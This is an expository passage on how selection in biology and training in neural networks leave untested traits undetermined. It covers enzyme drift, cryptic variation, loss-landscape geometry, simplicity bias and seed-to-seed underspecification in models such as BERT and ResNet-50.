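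Leiby and Marx expected bacteria to retain the ability to use foods that they process much like glucose. They compared the chemical reactions each food requires in a computer model of the cell's metabolism, but similarity to glucose did not predict which abilities improved or declined. Trade-offs are not the rule in other organisms either. In *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution*, Tarkington and Zufall (2024) evolved *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, in environments that differed in temperature and chemicals. They found few trade-offs and many improvements in conditions the populations had not encountered, some of them larger than the improvement in the selected condition.

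Adaptation can also worsen the side effects of mutations on traits that selection does not act on. Chihoub, Pintard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation*, studied mutations in one essential enzyme at different stages of 15,000 generations of *E. coli* evolution. In fitter bacteria, the mutations had smaller effects on fitness but more severe and widespread side effects on other traits.

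### Abilities that come with the selected one

Some untested abilities can be explained without a history of selection or drift. In 2013 Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner simulated metabolic networks built from chemical reactions known in living things. A program repeatedly swapped one reaction for another at random and kept each swap only if the network could still make everything a cell needs from glucose alone. After many swaps, little remained of the starting network except the ability to live on glucose.

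Barve and Wagner then tested each network on 49 other carbon sources. A typical network could support life on about five of them, and some could on as many as 44, although the program had required only glucose. The reactions that turn glucose into the parts of a cell also connect other carbon sources to the same pathways, so it is hard to build a network that can use only glucose.

The simulation records only whether growth is possible. It leaves out gene regulation and the resources needed to make enzymes, both of which affect how well a real bacterium grows. It still shows that requiring one ability can make others likely simply because most of the solutions have them.

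### Enzymes that drift under a fixed test

In Lenski's populations, neutral and beneficial mutations spread together, but experiments on single enzymes can separate the two. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and most also act weakly on compounds other than their main target. Biologists call these side activities promiscuous.

Bloom, Romero and colleagues (2007) worked with a bacterial P450 enzyme in *Neutral genetic drift can alter promiscuous protein functions, potentially aiding functional evolution*. They copied its gene with random errors, tested each mutant on one compound, and discarded those that converted less than 75% as much of it as the original enzyme. The remaining mutants all had the same chance of entering the next round, however active they were, so every mutation that spread did so by neutral drift or by hitchhiking with another neutral one.

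Bloom and colleagues then measured the activity of 34 of the resulting enzymes on five other compounds. The enzymes had acquired an average of only four amino-acid changes each, but some side activities had risen or fallen nearly fourfold. Side activities tended to have changed more in enzymes with more mutations, which suggests that further drift would have produced larger differences.

The side activities did not all vary freely. One of the five compounds closely resembles the tested one, so the test indirectly protected activity on it, and activity on both rarely fell far. Activities on the other four spread more evenly in both directions. Two patterns accounted for 82% of all the variation: some enzymes were better or worse at everything, and some had shifted their preference between two chemical classes. Measurements on a few compounds could therefore help predict activity on similar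 ones, even if no one knows what each mutation does.

Amitai, Gupta and Tawfik (2007), in *Latent evolutionary potentials under the neutral mutational drift of an enzyme*, ran a similar experiment on PON1, an enzyme found in blood serum. After three rounds of mutation and selection, they had 311 variants that still performed the enzyme's main reaction. They called a variant neutral if both its main activity and the amount of enzyme produced were within two standard deviations of the original's. They also measured the original enzyme 147 times to see how often measurement error would look like a real change.

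The ratio between two activities had changed at least fivefold in 37 of the variants (12%), including eight of the 111 strictly neutral ones (7%), but in only one of the 147 control measurements. Six variants, three of them strictly neutral, had become resistant to a chemical that blocks the original enzyme. Only seven variants had more than doubled their total activity on any side compound, and none of these was strictly neutral. Drift mostly changed the balance between side activities, often by weakening some more than others.

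Both experiments define neutrality by a laboratory test. Bloom and colleagues point out that the natural function of their P450 enzyme is not known for certain, so a mutation neutral in their experiment might harm a wild bacterium. This is hardly a defect for the present question, because the experimenters knew exactly what the test measured and could see how much changed outside it.

### Hidden variation and later adaptation

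If drift produces cryptic variants, which differ only in untested situations, some may happen to suit the next environment. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner tested this on a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme, in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme* (2011). They let populations accumulate mutations while selection preserved the ribozyme's activity, then required the ribozymes to act on a chemically altered target. Populations with a lot of cryptic variation adapted about six times faster than those with little, according to the review *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*. Some of the cryptic variants suited the new target before selection favoured them.

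*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a similar result that Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner obtained in 2019 with a fluorescent protein in *E. coli*. They let mutations build up while the protein kept its yellow glow, then selected for green. Populations with this cryptic variation reached higher fitness than those without it. Their evolution was also harder to predict, because they ended up with more varied genotypes, whereas populations without it converged on similar ones. Some of the accumulated mutations had been slightly harmful, but they made other routes to green accessible.

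Initial performance at a new function can also be a poor guide to later performance. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) selected four related enzymes for the same new function. One that performed badly at first eventually performed much better than the others.

In a mathematical model by Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), tolerance of mutations can speed up or slow down adaptation, depending on the population's size, its mutation rate and which phenotypes are accessible from which genotypes. Variation can also be hidden without being neutral. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* traced a hidden difference in how a laboratory worm develops to a gene variant that also affects its sperm number and egg-laying. The variant gives the worms a strong competitive advantage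 in the laboratory, so the hidden difference may have spread as a side effect of selection.

Stress inside the cell can expose hidden variation too. Hsp90 is a protein that helps many other proteins fold. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that fruit flies with reduced Hsp90 sometimes developed deformed eyes, wings or legs, and that the kind of deformity depended on the flies' genetic background. By breeding from affected flies, they made some deformities common within a few generations, and these persisted even in flies with normal Hsp90. Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that the flies had carried the relevant gene variants all along and that Hsp90 had masked their effects. In 2010, however, Valeria Specchia and colleagues found that a shortage of Hsp90 also lets mobile pieces of DNA move around the genome, so some of the deformities may have come from new mutations.

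### Belyaev's foxes

In the best-known case of several traits changing during selection for one, Soviet researchers bred farmed silver foxes for tameness. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the experiment in 1959 with 30 males and 100 females. In each generation, his team selected foxes by how they reacted to people, and typically let no more than about 5% of males and 20% of females breed. Within a few decades, most of the foxes were friendly to humans. Some also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, as many dogs do, although nobody had selected for these features. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had altered the hormones that guide development, and that this had changed the foxes' appearance.

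Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that 12.4% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farmed foxes. Curled tails occurred in 9.4% of the tame foxes and 0.8% of the ordinary ones. Floppy ears, perhaps the most famous of these traits, were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019) that some of the traits were older than the experiment. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had farmed since the late nineteenth century, and photographs from the 1920s show tame foxes there, some with white patches. Trut and colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were very different from Belyaev's.

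The objection refutes the popular story that selection for tameness created these features from nothing. It does not explain why white patches and curled tails became more common in the tame line than in other farmed foxes. Belyaev may have been right about hormones, or genes for these features may have been inherited along with genes for tameness. Chance alone could also have made a rare variant common, because the tame line came from only 130 founders and few of its males bred. These explanations are hard to separate because Belyaev had one tame line, whereas Lenski could compare twelve populations under the same selection.

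## The mathematics of equally good solutions in neural networks

Biologists can list a whole genotype network only for very short molecules. The corresponding set for a neural network contains every setting of the weights that gives zero loss on the training data. Mathematicians can calculate the size of this set even for large networks.

### The size of the zero-loss set

A neural network consists of neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and apply a fixed function to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) treats each number that the network must fit as one equation in its weights. One equation in three unknowns usually defines a surface, two define the curve where two surfaces cross, and each further equation removes another dimension. For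 a network with n weights and m numbers to fit, the set of weight settings that give zero loss therefore has dimension n − m.

Exceptional data can break this rule, but Cooper proved that an arbitrarily small change to the training labels restores it. The proof assumes that the output varies smoothly with the weights, and it does not guarantee that any solution exists. A second proof shows that solutions exist for ordinary layered networks with suitable neurons if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

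A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and a single output has 12,001 weights, counting the constant that each neuron adds to its sum. If it fits 500 training examples perfectly, its zero-loss set has 11,501 dimensions. Around a typical solution, the loss curves upwards in 500 directions and is flat in the others. When each right answer consists of several numbers, each number counts as a separate equation, as *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) explains.

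The data may constrain even fewer directions in practice. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained a digit classifier with about 200,000 weights, but let the weights move only along randomly chosen directions. With 750 directions, far fewer than the 60,000 training images, it reached 90% of its usual performance. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) develops the theory behind such experiments.

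Engineers usually pre-train large language models on far more words than the models have weights, so counting equations does not guarantee any free directions. The loss also cannot reach zero, because the next word is rarely certain. But fine-tuning uses much less text. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 answers of 500 words each. Keeping the loss fixed on each of those 5 million words imposes 5 million conditions, which leaves at least 6.995 billion directions in which the weights can change slightly.

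### Paths between solutions

John Maynard Smith argued that working proteins must form connected networks if evolution is to move between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues looked for similar connections between image classifiers in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018). They trained two networks from different random starting weights, then tested networks at points along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. For one common design, the test error reached 90% halfway along the line, the same as guessing among ten categories.

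They then allowed the path one bend. Their program repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. By the end, training loss and test error were nearly constant along the whole path. A second search between the same two networks put the bend at a distance of 29.6 from the first bend, compared with 50 between the networks themselves, so there are many such paths.

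Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions and used the loss to move the chain sideways, away from regions of high loss. The loss stayed almost constant along the finished path, although the test error rose slightly. They conjectured that good solutions form a single connected region.

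Moving along these paths changes what a network does. Draxler and colleagues found that any two of the solutions they connected shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along, which reduces error only if the two networks make different mistakes. Averaging with the network 40% of the way along was already as accurate as averaging with the network at the other end.

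### Symmetries and hidden differences

Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same for every input. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, is one example. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output zero if their summed input is negative and otherwise output the sum unchanged. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it also leaves the network's output the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish these symmetries from transformations that preserve the output only on particular data, or the average loss only on one distribution. The symmetries correspond to changes that are neutral everywhere, while the other transformations include conditionally neutral changes.

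Suppose the neurons in the earlier example use the S-shaped tanh curve. Mathematicians have proved that, apart from exceptional cases, two such networks compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. Both operations change the parameters in discrete jumps, so none of the 11,501 free directions is a symmetry. Any continuous movement along the zero-loss set therefore changes the network's output on some untested input.

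With ReLUs, 1,000 of the flat directions, one for each hidden neuron, only rescale weights and don't change the network's behaviour. That leaves about 10,500. But ReLU networks can have other symmetries that are hard to find, and *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) lists whether symmetries exist and how many there are as open questions. Symmetry can also make directions flat when a network has no spare weights, as *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) shows for a simple class of networks. The number of flat directions alone therefore doesn't show how much behaviour is free to vary.

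Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have especially many symmetries. Each of their components called attention heads uses two weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. For a head of width 64, this gives 64², or 4,096, independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

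Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used such symmetries to align independently trained models before mixing their weights. They measured the barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the average loss at its ends. For Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, alignment lowered the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. Before alignment, the worst mixture gives the correct next piece of text about 1% of the probability that the two models give it, compared with about 80% after alignment.

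This extends *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), which reported the first nearly level straight paths between separately trained GPT-2 models. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that networks can be mixed without reordering any neurons if they are wide enough, so alignment is sometimes unnecessary. The result does not hold for every model. The barrier for OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, stayed much higher than for a Pythia model of similar size. A low barrier also does not show that two models behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, because it measures only the loss on the text used for the comparison.

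Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, proved a general result about networks that give the same answers on all the training data. Suppose a random walk starts at one solution and moves among those connected to it by continuous paths along which the training answers stay the same. The network's answer to a new input will vary during the walk, provided that at least one such change to the weights alters that answer.

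*Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for collecting such networks. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on the loss surface and gives the ball a random push away from a solution. Simulated gravity and friction then bring it to rest at another minimum. In a demonstration with seven training points, the resulting curves passed through every point and spread apart elsewhere.

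### What gradient descent leaves in place

The effect of the starting weights has an exact formula when the output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. Write φ(x) for the features of input x, stack the features of the training examples as the rows of a table Φ, and let y be the list of right answers. If a perfect fit exists and the steps are small enough, gradient descent on squared error goes from the starting weights w₀ to

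w = w₀ + Φ⁺(y − Φw₀)

The bracket contains the errors at the start. Φ⁺, the pseudoinverse of Φ, converts them into the smallest change of weights that corrects them all. As before, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. The answer to a new input x is then

f(x) = φ(x)ᵀΦ⁺y + φ(x)ᵀ(I − Φ⁺Φ)w₀

The first term depends on the training data and the second on the starting weights. The matrix I − Φ⁺Φ keeps exactly the part of w₀ that the data do not constrain. This part adds nothing to the model's output on any training input, but it can add a lot on other inputs.

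For example, let the features be 1, x and x², and let the training data require outputs of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If all weights start at zero, gradient descent finds (x + x²)/2. If the weight on x starts higher than the weight on x² by δ, this adds (δ/2)(x − x²) to the result. With δ = 1 the model learns x, and with δ = −1 it learns x². At x = 3 the three models output 6, 3 and 9. The starting weights have no effect at the two training points and a small effect between them, but their effect at x = 3 is 24 times as large as at x = 0.5.

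A very wide network behaves approximately like such a model, with the slopes of its output at the starting weights as its features. In other networks the features change during training, and the flat directions change with them. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by adding random noise to the weights of a trained digit classifier. Noise that included the flat directions at the solution cut the classifier's accuracy to 15%. When they recalculated the directions step by step and confined the noise to the non-flat ones, accuracy stayed at about 99%. The zero-loss set is curved, so a long straight step along a flat direction leaves it.

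### What moves a network along the set

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, keeps acting after a network fits its data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that a network that starts in the set of weights with zero training loss stays arbitrarily close to that set if the decay is weak enough. The decay then moves the network along the set toward smaller weights. This could explain grokking, in which a network gets a perfect training score but fails a held-out test, then passes it after much longer training. Its behaviour on unseen inputs changes completely during the extra training, even though the training loss hardly moves.

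Noise can also move a network along the set of equally good solutions. In 2020 Guy Blanc and colleagues showed that when training adds a new random error to the correct answer at every step, the network drifts towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights affect the output less.

The simplest case is a model whose output is the product uv and whose correct output is 1. Every pair with uv = 1 is a solution, and the loss is flattest around those with u = v. If e is the current error and η the step size, one gradient step changes u to u − ηev and v to v − ηeu. This multiplies the imbalance, u² − v², by exactly 1 − η²e². If the training answers are clean, the error goes to zero and the imbalance stops changing. Noise in the answers keeps the error from staying at zero, so the imbalance shrinks until u and v are equal.

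That drift is harmless, since all pairs with the same product compute the same function. In a slightly larger model, drift can also change behaviour. The model's output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, and every training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a target output of 2. If all four weights start at the same tiny positive value, gradient descent without noise relies almost entirely on x₂, because the larger input makes u₂ and v₂ grow faster. u₁v₁ ends near 0 and u₂v₂ near 1, so the model outputs roughly 0 for the new input (1, 0).

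Noise in the right answers reverses this. The output is half as sensitive to the weights when the model relies on x₁, so the products drift to 2 and 0, and the answer to (1, 0) becomes 2. With a step size of 0.01 and a typical error of 1 in each right answer, the change takes more than 50,000 steps. The model fits the true answer about equally well before and after the change. The same noise does not change the balance of weights in the simpler model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with two equal inputs, because all of that model's solutions are equally flat.

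In 2021 Alex Damian and colleagues proved that training with noisy labels behaves as though the loss included a penalty on curvature. In 2022 Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora described how training drifts among equally good solutions under general kinds of noise. The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, so it can continue long after the loss levels off. They also showed that in one simple class of models, this drift can let training find a rule that uses κ of D inputs from a number of examples proportional to κ log D, whereas gradient descent that stays close to its starting weights needs a number proportional to D.

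These theorems assume small steps, and the strongest ones assume random errors in the training labels. The noise from choosing random batches disappears once a network fits every example exactly, so it may not keep the drift going on its own. Real training runs also often stop before a slow drift has finished.

The drift of a network towards flat regions of the loss resembles the movement of large populations towards mutation-tolerant genotypes. Neither process needs a score that rewards tolerance. The biological effect depends on competition between lineages, but a single network can drift this way because noise disturbs it more where the loss is steep.

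### Why simple functions are common

Schaper and Louis found that common RNA shapes tend to evolve because vastly more sequences produce them. Ard Louis and others then asked whether neural networks have a similar imbalance, with the weights as the genotype and the function as the phenotype. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis proposed a general rule for maps from inputs to outputs, including the map from RNA sequences to shapes:

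P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that a random input produces the output f. K(f) is the complexity of f, roughly the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Each extra bit of complexity reduces the upper bound on the probability by the same factor. Because this is only an upper bound, a simple output can still be rare.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested the idea on neural networks in 2019. They drew ten billion random settings of the weights of a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions appeared over and over, although even one repeat would have been almost impossible if all functions were equally likely. The most common functions were very simple.

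Fitting the training data excludes many functions but does not remove this imbalance. If the data give the right answer for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit. A function chosen uniformly at random from these would get half of the remaining inputs right on average. If the probability of choosing each function is instead proportional to the share of weight settings that compute it, the chosen function is usually simple, and the model does well when the true rule is simple.

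In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues used gradient descent to train small networks thousands of times and recorded all the test answers from each run. They compared how often each set of answers occurred with an estimate of how often it would occur among random weights that fit the training data. The two frequencies were strongly correlated across several network designs and data sets. This suggests that much of the bias toward simple functions comes from the network itself, although the details of training also have an effect.

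In 2025 Mingard and colleagues varied networks' bias toward simple functions while keeping the task the same. Larger random starting weights push some networks into a "chaotic" regime, where complex functions become more likely. These networks could still fit the training data but did worse on new inputs when the true rule was simple. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in ordinary networks the bias was strong enough to offset this growth.

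The experiments used small networks and tasks for which complexity is easy to estimate. Nobody can list the functions of a large language model in this way. The simplest rule also may not be the one an engineer intended. When two inputs always agree in training, as with the frog's flies and dark moving dots, relying on either may be equally simple, or the unwanted rule may be simpler.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures the room around a solution more precisely. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of distance in m directions and is flat in the rest, λ is m/2. A direction in which the loss rises only with the fourth power of distance contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. Such unusually flat points occur, for instance, where a network has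 more neurons than its task needs.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit the data. With N examples, the weight it gives to a region is roughly proportional to e^(−NL) × N^(−λ), where L is the average loss per example and λ is lower for solutions with more room around them. If two solutions have the same loss, a million examples make the one whose λ is lower by 1 about a million times more likely than the other. With that much data, though, a difference of only 0.00014 in average loss offsets a difference of 10 in λ. The room around a solution therefore matters most for behaviour that does not affect the loss. It is still unclear how closely ordinary training follows these odds in large networks.

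### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Mutation and gradient descent affect untested traits very differently, although the result of Whitelam and colleagues might suggest that the two methods are interchangeable. In one version of the mutation scheme, a program adds a random number of typical size σ to each weight and keeps the change only if the loss does not rise. On average, this moves the network about 0.4σ in the direction of steepest descent per attempt. But in a network with a billion weights, each accepted change moves it a total distance of about 32,000σ, nearly all of it perpendicular to that direction. Blind mutation therefore changes untested traits at random, whereas plain gradient descent changes them only as a side effect of lowering the loss.

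The equivalence also requires small mutations to a single network. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. A biological population also holds many variants at once, whereas a training run normally produces one model. Engineers may then deploy millions of copies of that model, all with the same hidden weaknesses.

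Writers on AI risk disagree about what this implies. Some compare training to breeding and argue that both constrain only the traits under selection. Tigers, for example, are bright orange partly because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so evolving to hide from prey did not make them hard for humans to see. These writers consider a model even less predictable than a bred animal, because breeders start with a familiar species, whereas engineers start with random weights.

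Critics reply that this treats all models with the same score as equally likely, which contradicts the evidence for simplicity bias. They add that engineers have far finer control than breeders, since engineers can specify the right output for billions of inputs. Defenders of the comparison answer that a bias towards simple functions need not favour safe ones, and that nobody knows which data would make the intended behaviour the simplest fit.

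Starting weights, noise, weight decay and the design of the network also affect behaviour that the training signal doesn't test, some of them in predictable ways. But none of these influences depends on what the engineers want. Engineers can constrain a trait by adding training examples that test it, once they notice that the trait matters.

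## Repeated training on the same data

The most direct way to find out how much of a model's behaviour training leaves to chance is to train the model again on the same data with a different seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If a behaviour changes when only the seed is changed, the data and the training signal did not determine that behaviour.

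### One hundred copies of BERT

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models got between 83.6% and 84.8% of held-out sentence pairs right.

When two sentences in the training data share most of their words, the first usually implies the second, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues used a test called HANS, in which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%, a spread that did not show up on the ordinary test.

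In 2022 Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found traces of these differences in the weights. They took pairs of fine-tuned text classifiers and measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. The models fell into clusters, with low loss between members of the same cluster and a barrier of higher loss between clusters. On unfamiliar sentences, one cluster mostly ignored word order, while another relied on rough rules about sentence structure. A run thus seems to end up with one strategy or another rather than something in between. They tested only straight lines, so curved paths like those of Garipov and Draxler may still connect the clusters.

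### Underspecification and mismatch

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a large team mostly at Google, repeated the BERT experiment and ran similar ones on images, medical records and genes. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they call a training procedure underspecified if, with the same data and network design, it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper appeared in a journal in 2022. Its experiments are now of historical interest, but later researchers still use its definition.

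Underspecification differs from a plain mismatch between training and use. As an example of such a mismatch, D'Amour and colleagues describe a program that learned to diagnose skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, and the program relied heavily on the ink. Because the ink helped predict the diagnosis, the best-scoring model had to use it. Every training run that scores well on those photographs should have the same defect, which would appear when the program was given photographs of unmarked skin.

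When a training procedure is underspecified, some top-scoring model behaves as intended, but nothing in the procedure favours it over the others. Identically trained models then fail in different ways, or only some of them fail. Repeating the training run therefore helps to distinguish underspecification from a mismatch. If all the models do equally badly on a stress test, a mismatch is the more likely cause. If their results vary much more on the stress test than on the ordinary test, the procedure is underspecified.

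A standard model of epidemics shows how this can happen even if the model is exactly right. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 equally well. In the first case, each infected person initially infects βD = 1.2 others, and about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, each infects 3 others, and the peak is about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D, just as the untested answer in the two-weight model depended on the starting weights. Epidemiologists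 resolve the ambiguity with outside information, such as how long patients shed the virus.

The two inputs that always agree have a close counterpart in genetics. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers can't tell from the data which of them matters, and they usually keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representative variants. The training data came from British people, and all the scores did about equally well on that population. On people of other backgrounds, the scores' accuracy varied far more and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy in the British group (rank correlation 0.135). A standard rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice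 in the British group and no better in the other group.

Underspecified models can also each have their own weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues showed this mathematically for very wide networks with random first layers. For any one network, there is a small shift of the inputs that triples its error but hardly affects another network trained in the same way, even though the two have indistinguishable error on ordinary inputs.

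### The spread on stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly retrained larger networks and gave every copy an ordinary test and a stress test, which uses inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch with 50 seeds. They also ran fine-tuning 30 times on BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million other images. The stress tests used distorted copies of the ordinary test images, as well as ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

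| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation greatly reduced the accuracy of every ResNet-50, but by different amounts. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs should be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. The limited number of test images can't explain the gap on pixelated images, because with 50,000 images it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

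BiT did much better on average, but its spread was not smaller on every test. Its runs all began from one pre-trained model, so they show only the variation that fine-tuning adds. The ordinary test score had no clear correlation with accuracy on the distorted images, so nobody could have used it to choose a robust model. For BiT, it had a modest correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet (0.47).

Ten models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The evidence from ten skin-disease models is weaker. They also appeared to differ more for some skin types than overall, but chance variation in the test images could explain most of that. Only one skin type, with 798 images, showed a difference that looked systematic.

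A model that predicts sudden kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead gave a clearer result. Hospitals do most blood tests on a morning routine and order extra ones for patients who worry the staff, so a test's timing helps predict risk. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on the records of about 700,000 patients, using three network designs and five seeds for each. They then shifted the recorded times by several hours and deleted blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis. The models did worse, and the gaps between them widened. In two models that differed only in their seed, these changes altered decisions mostly for different patients. A version trained without time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test data, so the models did not need the timing to score well.

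For language, the team pre-trained BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and again it was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on HANS (rank correlation 0.07). The team also measured how strongly the models' associations between jobs and gender correlated with American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 when the models judged how similar two sentences are, and from 0.26 to 0.51 when they worked out whom a pronoun refers to. The second range is slightly wider than the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers had found across different types of model.

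Fine-tuned models from the same pre-training run tended to resemble one another in these associations. Some untested behaviour is therefore set during pre-training and survives fine-tuning, so repeating only the fine-tuning, which takes less compute, will miss this source of variation. D'Amour and colleagues also expect their figures to understate the problem because they mostly varied only the seeds, whereas engineers also make many arbitrary choices about step sizes, batch sizes and the form of the data.

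### Different decisions behind one score

Two models can disagree about individual cases even on inputs like those they were trained on. Pairs of the ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images, although their overall scores were nearly identical. On ObjectNet they disagreed about half the time. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun call this predictive multiplicity, where several models for the same problem have similar accuracy but conflicting predictions. Using records for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, they found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that contradicted it for over 17% of people. For those defendants, the prediction would depend on an arbitrary choice between models.

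Differences between seeds also make it harder to establish that one method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) extends a statistical model of how often medical imaging papers wrongly claim that one method is better. Under the original model, which left out seeds, the chance of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of papers on classifying images and 53% of those on outlining organs or tumours. The extension adds variation between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, about the middle of the values in published repeat studies.

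The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of at least √2, or 1.4, points, however many patients are in the test. By their formula, if each method has been trained once and one leads by a single point, the chance that it is really no better is still about 24%, even with an unlimited number of test images. A lead of 2.3 points brings that chance down to 5%, but a test of realistic size requires a larger lead. Sanchez and colleagues recommend doubting any lead below about three points. They warn that their estimate of seed variation comes from small data sets and that the variation may be lower in large ones, although differences could still be large for particular groups of patients.

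### Where the runs agree

There is also good evidence that training runs converge. In a 2024 study of image classifiers, Jialin Mao and colleagues described each network by the probabilities it gave to every category for every image. With thousands of images, these descriptions contain so many numbers that networks could in principle take very different routes through the space of possible predictions. Mao and colleagues found that the networks stayed close to a single surface with few dimensions, even when they differed in size, design, starting weights and training method. A network's design affected its route somewhat, and other choices hardly did. Larger networks followed a similar route to smaller ones, but faster.

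Language models show something similar. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, a collection of ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few runs that went wrong. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used this collection and trained 18 more models, with six seeds for each of three quite different designs.

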